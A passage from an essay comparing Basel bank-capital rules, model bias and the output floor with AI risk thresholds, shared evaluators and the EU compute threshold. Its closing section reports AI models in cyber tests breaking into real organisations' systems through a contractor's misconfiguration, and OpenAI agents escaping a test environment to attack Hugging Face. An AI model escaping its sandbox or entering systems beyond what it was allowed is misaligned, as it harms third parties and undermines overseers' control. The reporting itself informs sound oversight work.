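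The bias was strongest where banks gained the most from it. It was larger for companies with low PDs, because required capital rises fastest with PD there. It was also larger at banks with little capital to spare and at those that earned most of their income from lending. Banks with capital ratios below 9.9% clearly underestimated defaults, while those above 16.7% did not. The bias was therefore common among weaker banks but not universal, and it left the banks least able to absorb losses with too little capital.

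When a portfolio moved to the IRB approach, the PDs of existing borrowers did not change significantly, so banks do not seem to have simply rewritten their old estimates. But among loans under the IRB approach, PDs underestimated defaults in 2010 by about 1 percentage point more for loans made in the year after Basel II took effect than for those made in the year before. Loans under the standardised approach showed no such difference.

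### Deliberate or not

Behn and colleagues do not allege fraud, but they think the most natural explanation is that banks used the freedom the rules gave them to lower their capital requirements. Much of a PD estimate comes from a company's accounts, but it can also include judgments about the company's managers or competitors, and a bank can leave out unfavourable ones. Interest rates support this explanation, because banks charged more on the loans with the lower estimates, which suggests they knew these loans were riskier. The register did not record interest rates, so the researchers inferred them for a smaller sample from repayments and companies' accounts.

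Banks could also have become biased without intending to. Suppose five banks estimate a company's PD at 0.5%, 0.75%, 1%, 1.25% and 1.5%, and the true figure is 1%. The estimates are right on average, but the bank with the lowest one needs the least capital and can offer the cheapest loan, so it probably wins the business. Economists call this the winner's curse. Because of it, different models can leave the banking system short of capital even if their errors are random.

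Behn and colleagues accept that this may have happened too, but they doubt that it explains everything, given the higher interest rates. They also considered whether rigid rules had stopped banks from correcting poor models. If so, the bias should have been smaller where banks had more discretion, but it was larger under the advanced IRB approach, in which banks estimated more of the inputs themselves.

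The lower capital requirements also affected where banks lent. After the reform, banks that adopted the IRB approach increased their lending by about 9% relative to other banks, especially to companies with low estimated PDs, whose defaults the banks underestimated most. The lower requirements therefore encouraged many of the largest German banks to lend to similar borrowers, although each bank used its own models.

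### Evidence from other countries

The economists Matthew Plosser and João Santos studied syndicated loans in the United States, where several banks estimate the risk of the same borrower. Banks with less capital tended to give lower risk estimates than the other banks in the syndicate. Behn and colleagues, who studied business loans in only one country, cite this work as confirming their findings in a different setting.

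Mike Mariathasan and Ouarda Merrouche examined 115 banks in 21 OECD countries and found that average risk weights fell after supervisors approved the banks' models, with the largest falls at weakly capitalised banks. A fall alone would not prove that banks manipulated their models, because the Committee had designed the IRB approach to require slightly less capital and to reward safe lending. But that design does not explain as easily why risk weights fell most at weakly capitalised banks.

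The European Central Bank, which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, reviewed their internal models from 2016 to 2021. It carried out 200 investigations at 65 banks and recorded more than 5,000 shortcomings. The resulting corrections raised risk-weighted assets by about 12%, or €275 billion, which requires €22 billion more capital at the 8% minimum. This suggests that the models' faults had mostly lowered capital requirements. But the increase does not measure how far the models' estimates were below actual losses, because the reviewers were checking whether models met the rules and often required extra capital until a bank fixed a fault. The central bank let banks continue to use internal models.

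### How much variation is legitimate

Banks can reasonably defend the differences in their risk weights because they lend to different customers, under different bankruptcy laws, and have different records of past losses. The Basel Committee attributes up to three quarters of the variation in average risk weights for credit risk to real differences in what banks hold.

The Committee reached this figure partly by giving each bank the industry's average risk weight for each class of asset. The mix of assets alone then explained about half the variation. The Committee tentatively estimated that real risk and banks' methods contributed about equally to the remaining variation, within each class, so asset mix and real risk together explained about three quarters of the total. This second estimate is weak because the Committee could not observe the true risk of the loans inside each class.

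Banks can also disagree about a single borrower because they use different data. Governments and large companies seldom default, so a bank may have almost no losses from which to estimate LGD. Supervisors visited some of the outlying banks in the Basel Committee's loan exercise and found that several had applied data from medium-sized companies to much larger ones or used judgment to adjust thin data, though their outlying estimates were not necessarily wrong.

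The banks' point about thin data is a good explanation for why estimates vary, but it cannot easily explain the bias in Germany. A PD describes the company rather than the particular loan, since a default on one loan normally puts all the company's loans into default. Two banks may still have different information about the company, but random gaps in that information would make some estimates too high and others too low. There is no obvious reason why the low ones should come from the bank whose estimate sets its capital, or from banks that are short of capital.

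### Whether a common rule caused the bias

The German comparison is between two Basel II methods, so it does not show that harmonisation itself lowered the estimates. Banks had an incentive to lower them because the estimates determined their capital requirements. A country that had developed the IRB approach on its own would have given its banks the same incentive. The accord spread that incentive to many countries at about the same time.

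The evidence also does little to explain how the crisis began, because the German estimates date from 2008 onwards, when it was already under way. The bias is better evidence of what model-based rules could do in a later crisis. If a recession leaves many banks short of capital at once, more of them will gain from low estimates just as defaults are rising.

Greater variety among models would not remove this incentive, because each bank can reach a low figure in its own way. Making the models more alike would not remove it either. In the example of the four banks, if a supervisor told every bank in the second row to use the median, all four would use a PD of 0.75% and still be short of capital. When the Basel Committee considered giving banks benchmark estimates in 2013, it warned that less variation should not come with a general fall in risk-weighted assets. It also considered minimum or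 fixed values for some estimates, and it later adopted an output floor. Such limits can restrain a shared bias, but they make banks depend more on figures that the Committee chooses, which can also be wrong.

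## Basel III and its slow, uneven adoption, 2009–2026

The output floor was the last in a series of reforms that the Basel Committee began in July 2009. Most of the faults they addressed predated the crisis. The Committee agreed on the main reforms within about eight years, but countries have taken much longer to adopt some of them. In early December 2026, the United States still had no final rule for the last set.

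### A year of stress in the VaR calculation

Under the 1996 rule, a calm year lowered VaR at every bank at once. The July 2009 package, known as Basel 2.5, kept the old charge and added a second one based on stressed VaR. To calculate stressed VaR, a bank runs its model on today's positions with prices from a twelve-month period of heavy losses, such as 2007–2008.

The bank with a one-day VaR of $10 million had a charge of about $95 million. If its one-day VaR is $25 million on the stressed year's prices, the second charge is about $237 million and the total is $332 million. If markets calm down and ordinary VaR halves, the total falls by 14%, whereas the old charge would have fallen by half. Banks therefore have less room to build up positions in quiet years. But most banks had their worst recent year at the same time, so many of them now rely on the same stressed period instead of the same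 calm one. They hold more capital, but a crisis very different from 2008 could still surprise them all.

The Committee also narrowed the gap that banks had used for conduits. A bank now had to count 50% of a short-term liquidity line instead of 20%, so a $100 million line backing ordinary company loans needed $4 million of capital instead of $1.6 million. The Committee removed the exemption for lines that conduits could use only in a general market disruption.

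### More capital, and a check on the weights

Basel III, which the Committee published in December 2010, addressed banks' thin capital. It left the total minimum at 8% of risk-weighted assets but raised the part that had to be common equity, the shareholders' own money, from 2% to 4.5%. It also added a conservation buffer of 2.5% on top of the minimum. A bank may use up the buffer in a bad year, but it must then restrict dividends and bonuses until the buffer is rebuilt. Large banks in 2006 had an average risk weight of about 45%, so the old common-equity minimum was 0.9% of their total assets. The new minimum plus the buffer would have been 3.2%.

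Large US banks have more than doubled their capital since the crisis, adding over $1 trillion, according to Federal Reserve staff (Aiken, Barger and colleagues, 2026, *Basel III proposal, GSIB surcharge proposal, and standardized approach proposal*). The Basel rules account for only part of this, because US regulators also introduced stress tests and set some requirements above the Basel level.

Other parts of Basel III answered faults that more capital alone would not have cured:

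- The leverage ratio of 3% limits how far a bank can grow by choosing assets with low risk weights.
- A liquidity rule makes banks hold enough liquid assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals, the maturity at which investors had abandoned conduits.
- The largest banks must hold a surcharge, because their failure would do the most harm to others.
- National supervisors can add a countercyclical buffer of up to 2.5% when lending grows too fast.

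The countercyclical buffer eases the old complaint that stricter rules at home hand business to foreign banks. If Sweden sets a buffer of 2%, other Basel members must apply it to their own banks' lending in Sweden, although this works only for that one buffer.

### Losses beyond the threshold

The Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB), which the Committee issued in January 2016 and revised in January 2019, dealt with the losses that VaR leaves out. It replaced VaR with expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases. Suppose two portfolios each have a 2% chance of losing $32 million. The first also has a 0.5% chance of losing $40 million, and the second a 0.5% chance of losing $400 million. Both have a 99% VaR of $32 million, but their expected shortfalls are

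(2 × 32 + 0.5 × 40) ÷ 2.5 = $33.6 million and (2 × 32 + 0.5 × 400) ÷ 2.5 = $105.6 million.

For normally distributed returns, replacing 99% VaR with 97.5% expected shortfall makes almost no difference, because the first is 2.33 standard deviations and the second is 2.34. The change matters when extreme losses are likelier than the normal distribution implies. It also removes much of the gain from pushing losses past the threshold.

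The FRTB also assumes that banks need longer than ten days to exit some positions, up to 120 days for the least liquid. This partly answers the critics who described the selling loop, since in a crisis every bank needs the same buyers. But the Committee scales the ten-day figure by the square root of time, so a 120-day horizon multiplies it by √12, or about 3.5. Danielsson had objected to that kind of scaling in 2000.

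Supervisors now approve models for one trading desk at a time, and a desk loses approval if its model's results don't match the desk's actual profits and losses closely enough. The Committee also limited how much capital banks can save by assuming that gains in one market will offset losses in another, an assumption that had varied widely between banks' models.

### How the output floor works

In December 2017 the Committee restricted the models banks use for loans. It stopped banks from using their own estimates of loss given default for large companies and other banks, where data on losses are scarcest, and set minimum values for several other estimates. It also added the output floor, which prevents a bank's risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of the standardised figure.

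Consider a bank with $100 million of loans and $4 million of capital.

| | Amount ($ million) | Weight from the bank's models | Standardised weight | Risk-weighted, models ($ million) | Risk-weighted, standardised ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home mortgages | 60 | 15% | 30% | 9 | 18 |
| Company loans | 40 | 55% | 100% | 22 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | | | 31 | 58 |

The floor is 72.5% of $58 million, or $42 million. That is more than the models' $31 million, so the floor binds. The bank's minimum capital rises from $2.5 million to $3.4 million, and its reported ratio falls from 12.9% to 9.5%. If the bank halves all its estimates of default risk, its requirement stays the same. The floor thus removes the reward for low estimates, which matters because banks' estimates had tended to be too low where those estimates determined the capital requirement.

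### Whether the floor makes banks more alike

When the floor binds, a bank's models no longer affect how much capital its next loan requires. The loan's effective risk weight is 72.5% of its standardised weight, which is 21.75% for a mortgage with a standardised weight of 30% and 72.5% for a company loan with a standardised weight of 100%. Suppose one bank's models give mortgages a weight of 10% and company loans 50%, and another's give them 20% and 40%. Without the floor, a company loan needs five times as much capital as a mortgage at the first bank and twice as much at the second. With the floor binding at both, it needs 3.3 times as much at each, so the two banks have the same incentives.

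The floor also brings back the cherry-picking of Basel I. At a bank bound by the floor, two company loans with the same standardised weight need the same capital, even if the bank's own model gives one a weight of 20% and the other 90%. The problem is smaller than under the 1988 rules because Basel III's standardised weights are finer, especially for mortgages, where they rise with the size of the loan relative to the value of the home.

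How much similarity the floor adds depends on how much banks' incentives differed before. In the Committee's 2013 exercise, banks mostly agreed on which borrowers were riskier but disagreed about how much capital they needed. A floor changes the amount of capital more than the order in which banks rank borrowers, and it does not affect a bank whose models already give a high enough total. The floor therefore seems worth the added similarity, because a bank that shares a wrong weight with others is safer with more capital. The similarity would do serious harm only if the Committee had set one of the standardised weights far too low.

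### From known fault to law

Each lag in the table starts from a year by which the Committee, its working group or a published critic had described the fault. The figures in brackets are the number of years from agreement on the standard to the date it took effect or is due to take effect.

| Fault | Known by | Standard agreed | Years to agree | EU | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaR based on calm years | 1996 | July 2009 | 13 | Dec 2011 (2.5) | Dec 2011 (2.5) | Jan 2013 (3.5) |
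| Capital that absorbs losses poorly | 1988 | Dec 2010 | 22 | Jan 2014 (3.0) | Jan 2014 (3.0) | Jan 2014 (3.0) |
| Capital ratios raised by arbitrage (leverage ratio) | 1999 | Dec 2010 | 11 | June 2021 (10.5) | Jan 2016 (5.0) | Jan 2018 (7.0) |
| VaR blind to losses beyond its threshold | 2000 | Jan 2016 | 16 | Jan 2027 (11.0) | Jan 2028 (12.0) | Proposed (10.9 so far) |
| Models that give very different or low figures (output floor) | 2013 | Dec 2017 | 4 | Jan 2025 (7.1) | Jan 2027 (9.1) | Not adopted (9.0 so far) |

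Some of these dates overstate how fully countries had adopted the rules. The EU's floor began at 50% in January 2025 and reaches 72.5% only in 2030. Until the end of 2032, EU banks may also use lower standardised risk weights for some mortgages and unrated companies when they calculate the floor. The dates for the new capital definition and the UK leverage ratio apply to the largest banks, and the capital definition was phased in over several years.

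The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the country's banks, first planned to apply the remaining Basel III rules from January 2025. It moved the date to July 2025, then January 2026 and finally 1 January 2027. The floor will start at 60% and reach 72.5% in January 2030. Banks that want to use their own models under the FRTB have until January 2028.

The EU applied the rest of the package in January 2025 but postponed the FRTB twice, each time by a year. It now takes effect in January 2027, with three years of relief to reduce its impact on capital while the EU waits to see what the United States and the UK do.

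The US entry in the last row makes American banks look less restrained than they are. As the law firm Holland & Knight explains, the largest already calculate their capital requirements using both a standardised method and internal models, and must meet the stricter result. For loans, this works like a 100% floor, though it uses American standardised weights.

### The American proposals of 2023 and 2026

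US regulators proposed their version of the remaining rules in July 2023. It would have raised large banks' capital requirements by up to 20%, according to the Hungarian business site Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026), and banks lobbied hard against it. Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, outlined a much softer version in September 2024, but the regulators never issued it. On 19 March 2026 they withdrew the 2023 plan and proposed a new one. The law firm Debevoise (2026) attributes the change to "significant backlash".

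The new plan would end internal models for loans and operational risk. The largest banks would all use one standardised method, which would be more detailed than the current one. For example, mortgage weights would depend on the size of the loan relative to the property's value. These banks could still use models for trading. On the same day, the Fed published plans for the surcharge on the largest banks, and it had already proposed changes to its stress test. Aiken and colleagues estimate how the proposals together would change the common equity that the largest banks need.

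| Proposal | Change in required common equity |
|---|---|
| Remaining Basel III rules | +1.4% |
| Surcharge on the largest banks | −3.8% |
| Stress test: trading losses and operational risk | −4.3% |
| Stress test: other changes | +1.9% |
| Total | −4.8% |

Taken alone, the first row suggests that adopting Basel III made American banks slightly safer. Barr, by then an ordinary governor, cast the only vote against the proposals. In *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Michael S. Barr* (2026), he adds the recent loosening of a US leverage rule and puts the fall in the tier 1 capital that the largest banks must hold at 6%, or $60 billion.

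He counts more than 20 material departures from Basel III that lower requirements. For trading, the plan rejects the output floor and uses the standardised result as a cap. Suppose the standardised method requires a bank to hold $100 million against its trading. If the bank's own model gives $50 million, it holds $50 million, whereas a 72.5% floor applied to trading alone would make it hold $72.5 million. If the model gives $120 million, the bank holds only $100 million. Using a model could therefore reduce a bank's requirement below the standardised figure but never raise it above that figure.

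The US plan would depart from Basel's securitisation rules through one parameter in the capital formula, p, which sets how much more capital a pool of loans needs after a bank has cut it into tranches. With p at 1, the tranches together need about twice the capital of the original loans, and with p at 0.5 about one and a half times. The Committee allows the lower value only for securitisations that are simple and transparent enough, while the US plan would allow it for all. The lowest risk weight for any tranche under the formula would be 15%, about twice the 7% of Basel II but below the 20% in the current US formula.

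The Fed's staff defend the package by arguing that the stress test and the new Basel charges cover some of the same trading and operational losses, so lowering one while raising the other leaves the combined requirement for these risks roughly unchanged. Barr disputes this for trading, where he calculates that the combined changes would lower the largest banks' overall requirements by 5.8%.

Mayer Brown, in *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026), took the single dissent as a sign that the rules would be final within the year. On 1 December Michelle Bowman, who succeeded Barr as vice chair for supervision, told Congress that she expected the Fed to vote that month (Schroeder, *Bowman*, 2026). Portfolio reported that bankers and lawyers expected few late changes. As of 4 December 2026, the rules were still at the proposal stage.

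### Why adoption took so long

Countries adopted the first reforms in about three years, while the crisis was fresh and governments still owned shares in rescued banks. Later reforms met more organised resistance. In the United States, the planned change in capital requirements went from an increase of up to 20% to a cut of about 5%, although the cut also includes changes outside Basel III. Banks were still pressing for further cuts. One rule they opposed would treat 10% of the unused part of a credit line as a loan when the bank can cancel the line at any time, as with credit cards. At present, banks need no capital for these lines. Under the rule, an unused $100 million line to a company with a 100% risk weight would require $0.8 million of capital. Banks say the rule could force them to cut lending, and regulators reply that banks may not cancel the lines in a crisis. Supervisors had the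 same argument over 364-day lines in the 1990s.

Each large jurisdiction also had a reason to wait for the others. When the UK moved its start date to 2027, its regulator said it wanted more clarity about American plans. EU law lets the European Commission postpone or change the trading rules if foreign competitors would otherwise gain an advantage. This waiting can last for years, since American and European banks can each point to the other side's delay. Mondaq's *US banking agencies propose sweeping overhaul of capital framework* warns that other countries may relax their rules in response to the US plan, and Barr fears a "race to the bottom".

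The complexity of the rules gave all sides more to argue about. Holland & Knight counts more than 1,500 pages in the 2026 US proposals. Changing a single parameter can be worth billions to a few banks and mean nothing to the public. Barr concedes that each departure might be defensible on its own, which is why a long list of them is hard to oppose.

Finally, work on the rules continued after the officials who wrote them had left office. The 2017 agreement came during Donald Trump's first term, the first US proposal under Joe Biden, and the second during Trump's second term. *Fed, banka sermayesi kurallarını yakında nihai hale getirmeyi planlıyor*, in the Turkish magazine Capital, reports that Bowman called the rules long overdue in her testimony.

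Harmonisation is only partly to blame for these delays. The Committee took four years to agree on the floor, and national authorities then took seven or more to adopt it. American banks would also have fought a purely national rule that raised their capital requirements by a fifth. The British and European delays are better evidence against the common standard, because both authorities had rules ready and held them back to avoid putting their banks at a disadvantage to a foreign competitor. But fear of foreign competition predates the accords, and without a common standard it might have prevented the stricter rules altogether.

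### What the delay allowed regulators to correct

Defenders of the slow pace can point to mistakes that regulators caught in time. The strongest example is the FRTB. The Committee estimated that the 2016 version would raise banks' capital requirements for trading by about 40% on average. After banks tested it, the Committee recalibrated several parts in 2019, and the estimate fell to about 22%. A country that had adopted the 2016 version immediately would have had to revise its rule.

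The US staff also found faults in the existing rules and earlier plans. They wanted the charge for operational risk to reflect the risks of businesses such as holding securities for clients. They suspected that high capital requirements for mortgage servicing had pushed that work to nonbank companies, which the Basel rules don't cover.

But over time, regulators can also weaken a rule and describe the change as a correction. The surcharge on the largest US banks depends partly on their use of short-term wholesale funding, which played a large part in the collapse of 2007. The Fed intended this component to make up 20% of the banks' scores, but it has made up about 30%, because they relied on such funding more than the Fed had expected. The 2026 plan would bring it back to 20%. Barr instead concludes that the problem is bigger than the Fed had thought. From 2016 to 2024, this funding grew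 from about 30% to 40% of the banks' risk-weighted assets. His reading is more convincing, because the scores should rise when banks rely more on risky funding.

Regulators could also have corrected many faults after adoption. The EU, for example, has applied the output floor since January 2025 at a low starting level and can still amend it. Delay was most useful for the FRTB, a new and untested method, and much less useful for the output floor, which is a single percentage applied to figures banks can calculate from the standardised rules.

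### The zero weight for governments' own debt

The Committee never repaired the common risk weight for government debt. Basel II let each country give a 0% weight to its own government's debt in its own currency, and Basel III kept this option. The EU extended it to the debt of every euro-area government, so a bank in Cyprus or Germany needed no capital for Greek bonds in euros.

A euro-area government cannot issue euros by itself, so the usual defence of a zero risk weight for government bonds, that a government can always repay debt in a currency it issues, does not apply to it. In March 2012 Greece's private creditors had to accept a cut of 53.5% in the face value of their bonds. The two largest banks in Cyprus lost about €4.5 billion, roughly a quarter of the country's annual output. A year later Cyprus closed one of them and made large depositors at both bear losses. The risk-weighted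 capital requirement for Greek bonds was zero, but a bank with €5 million of capital and €100 million of assets, including €20 million of these bonds, would have lost €10.7 million, more than twice its capital.

The zero risk weight let banks buy government bonds without raising capital, but it did not require them to buy. Greek bonds paid more than German ones, and banks could borrow against both at the European Central Bank. During the crisis, many Italian and Spanish banks bought more of their own governments' bonds, partly with cheap central-bank loans. These purchases tied each country's banks to one another and to the government that would have to rescue them.

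On the day it announced the output floor in December 2017, the Committee also published a discussion paper on government debt. The paper discussed small positive risk weights and an extra capital charge for banks with large holdings of one government's bonds. The Committee said it had reached no consensus to change its treatment of government debt, and it has not changed it since.

Caution about raising the weight on government bonds is reasonable, because banks need safe assets that they can sell quickly, and weights that rose with each downgrade could make all of a government's lenders sell at once. A charge for concentration would avoid most of that problem, because it would depend on the size of a bank's holdings rather than a rating. But Committee members supervise banks that lend to their own governments, and a higher weight would make those governments' borrowing more expensive. Any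 country could require capital for its own bonds without asking the Committee. The weight is uniform mainly because governments share an interest in it, and separate national rules would probably have produced the same result.

The leverage ratio covers only a small part of the gap. In the example, the 3% ratio requires €0.6 million of capital against bonds that lost €10.7 million. The new liquidity rule, by contrast, encourages banks to hold government bonds, because they are the easiest way to meet it.

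### The Fed's disclosed stress test

A single national regulator can also make banks more alike. Each year the Fed estimates how much capital each large US bank would lose in a hypothetical recession. The Fed uses this estimate to set the bank's stress capital buffer, which replaces Basel III's fixed 2.5% conservation buffer and must be at least as large.

For years, the Fed kept important details of its models secret. Ben Bernanke, its chairman, warned in 2013 of a "model monoculture", in which banks would copy the Fed's models and stop developing their own. The Federal Reserve (2019) decided to publish more but still held back the full models, because banks might stop looking for risks peculiar to themselves and might all buy the assets that fared well in the models, so that one shock would hit them together.

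A single error in the Fed's model is enough to create the second danger. Suppose two kinds of loan would each lose 8% in a severe recession, but the published model predicts 8% for one and 5% for the other. A bank that moves $10 billion from the first to the second lowers its projected loss in the test by $0.3 billion without becoming any safer. Because the model is published, every other bank can make the same calculation.

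The Fed had published a draft of this policy in December 2017. One response to the draft cited the stress test for the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Their regulator had disclosed the test in full, and a study found that this had made it ineffective. The government had to take over both companies in 2008.

The Federal Reserve (2025) reversed its position and published its models for comment, and it finalized the new system on 30 September 2026. *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports a vote of six to one, with Barr again dissenting. The Fed will now seek public comment every year on its scenarios and on important changes to its models. From 2028 it will also average each bank's last two results. A bank whose buffer would have jumped from 3% to 5% will first go to 4%, then to 5% a year later if the next test also produces 5%.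 The Fed expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in requirements without materially changing their total, according to TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*.

Disclosure lets outsiders find errors in a model and helps banks plan, because they can know how much capital a new business will require. The Fed acknowledged both benefits in 2019. Banking groups had sued the Fed over the secrecy of the test, and Hill (2026) reports in *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul* that they withdrew the case on 3 December 2026. As a partial safeguard, the final rule will also subject banks with large trading businesses to two different market shocks each year and count the larger loss.

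Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, expected comments to push requirements down, since banks would object to models that overstate their losses but not to those that understate them. He noted that the Fed acknowledged in its proposal that gaming would increase but did not estimate by how much. He also predicted that public review would slow changes to the models. In February 2026 the Fed froze banks' buffers at their existing levels while it considered the comments, and Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, called this the stagnation he had warned about. A one-year freeze is weak evidence of a lasting problem, although it came before the new system had started.

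Nobody has yet shown that banks are copying the disclosed models, and outsiders would find it hard to tell. *DFAST monoculture is its own test*, an article on Risk.net, points out that since the 2019 reforms only the eight largest US banks must run their own version of the test every year. Banks with less than $250 billion of assets no longer have to run one, so there are fewer independent results to compare with the Fed's.

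## How far AI developers already share risk thresholds and evaluation methods, 2023–2026

An AI risk threshold is a level of training compute, capability or estimated risk at which an AI developer must take stated measures. No binding worldwide threshold exists as a counterpart to Basel's 8% capital ratio, so the comparison mainly concerns a rule that governments might write in future. But developers already share several public tests, a few outside testers and, in the European Union, a legal threshold. The tests and testers have caused problems for several developers at once.

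### What a threshold can measure

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers can forecast it before training starts and measure it easily, but it is a poor guide to what the finished model can do. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, therefore recommend it only as a first filter for models that need a closer look.

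A capability threshold is more directly tied to the harm. It might be the point at which a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Checking whether a model has reached it requires an AI evaluation, a test of what the model can do or how it behaves.

A risk threshold directly limits the likelihood and severity of harm. In US aviation, for example, a failure that would prevent a safe landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler and colleagues think this is the best kind of threshold in theory, but they consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable to be the basis for deciding whether a company may release a model. They also warn that risk thresholds could give companies a reason to produce low estimates. German banks' estimates of loan defaults were too low in this way when those estimates determined the banks' capital requirements.

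The estimates had not improved much by the end of 2025. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) found that published attempts to estimate AI risk mostly measured capabilities. A test may show that a model can find flaws in software, but not how many criminals would use the model, whom they would attack or how much damage they would do.

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They did not agree on a common threshold, and each could define its own by capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or the way people would use the model.

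### The EU's compute threshold

The EU's AI Act has the clearest common number. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks) counts as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", and there is a presumption that it does if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at

6 × number of parameters × number of tokens.

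Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text the model learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold. Training it on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁵, so the presumption applies.

This threshold can go out of date as training becomes more efficient. If a model takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations to train and developers learn to build an equally capable one with half the compute, the new model will need only 6 × 10²⁴ operations and fall below the threshold. Every developer who uses the new method will escape the presumption, much as every bank benefited from a risk weight that was too low.

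The European Commission can respond by designating a single model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It can also change the threshold for everyone by a delegated act, a kind of secondary law, when better algorithms or hardware make this necessary, according to the Act on ai-act-law.eu. The European Parliament and the Council of member governments then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. This procedure could be much faster than a revision in Basel, where every member has to agree, but the Commission first has to notice that the threshold is out of date.

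Developers measure their own compute. They must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that they will, says the law firm Pinsent Masons. A developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but must base this argument on the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The compute threshold therefore identifies which models need attention, but disputes about their risk depend on evaluations.

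Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Amendments in July 2026 postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as AI in certain regulated products, but left the duties for general-purpose models in place (Mondaq, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*).

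A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how developers can meet those duties. The Commission accepts it as an adequate way to show compliance, and Anthropic is among the companies that signed it, according to Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*. Signatories agree to model systemic risks, but each one writes its own criteria for how much risk is acceptable. EU law therefore sets uniform rules for which models need scrutiny but gives developers much more discretion over when a model is too dangerous to release.

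### Company thresholds and outside checks

OpenAI sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels. A model at the High level could make existing ways to cause severe harm easier, and one at the Critical level could create new ways. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

Anthropic's CB-1 threshold concerns help with known chemical and biological weapons, and its CB-2 threshold concerns help with novel ones. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) puts Mythos 5 below CB-2, although the company judged that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

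These policies look alike, but nobody can convert one company's levels into the other's. A model could be above OpenAI's threshold and below Anthropic's even if neither company has made a mistake. An outsider comparing the policies has the same difficulty as an investor comparing the capital ratios of banks in countries with different risk weights.

| Threshold or test | Who sets it | Who produces the measurement | Who checks it |
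|---|---|---|---|
| EU compute threshold | EU lawmakers; the Commission can amend it | The developer | The Commission |
| Acceptable risk under the EU code | Each developer | The developer, often with outside evaluators | The Commission |
| High and Critical | OpenAI | OpenAI and testers it chooses | Outsiders whom OpenAI admits; the Commission for models in the EU |
| CB-1 and CB-2 | Anthropic | Anthropic and testers it chooses | Outsiders whom Anthropic admits; the Commission for models in the EU |
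| Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute | The institute | The institute | The institute, with comments from the developer |

Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* compares AI with nuclear energy, food, medicines and aviation. In those industries, government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk, and developers must show that their products meet it. AI companies mainly govern themselves. The European Commission's new powers narrow this difference, but only for models on the European market.

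Government institutes also test models before release. In late 2024 the American and British institutes published results from joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Because the same staff examine competing developers' models, this work spreads common methods even though no rule requires them.

Outside audits are becoming more common too. In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other large developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House that commits them to independent external auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to admit "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside the company and can follow a model's development. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work, and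 the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators objected in an open letter, arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

Few organisations can do this work, so developers tend to turn to the same ones. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, helped document an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Anthropic then hired METR to investigate incidents of its own, and says the agreement gives METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. A blind spot in METR's methods could affect what the public learns about both companies.

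### One contractor's error at four developers

Irregular, a security company, builds simulated computer networks and tests whether AI models can break into them. In several of its tests, models from four developers got into the systems of real organisations. The test environments were supposed to have no internet connection, but somebody had set them up wrongly.

| Developer | Real organisations whose systems its models entered | When the case became public |
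|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3, with a fourth case found later | July 2026; the fourth in September |
| OpenAI | 1 | August 2026 |
| Meta | 1 | August 2026 |
| Google | 3 | September 2026 |

The common cause was the supplier, Irregular. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure in Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*, and said that the models had not broken through any safeguards. A Meta spokesperson also blamed a "misconfiguration by Irregular", in a statement quoted in Willison's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. According to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, Irregular traced its customers' cases to one fault in one evaluation scenario. The fault may have reached further, since Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*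 (2026) describes three different scenarios.

The developers' own checks missed the fault for months. Google's case dates from May, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* dates one of Anthropic's cases to January. Anthropic began looking only in late July, after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. That attack had a different cause, a previously unknown software flaw that OpenAI's models had used to escape from a test environment.

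Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that six had led to a break-in. Someone who read 1,000 of the transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding one of the six. Two of the three affected organisations had noticed nothing before Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic could not reach the third at first.

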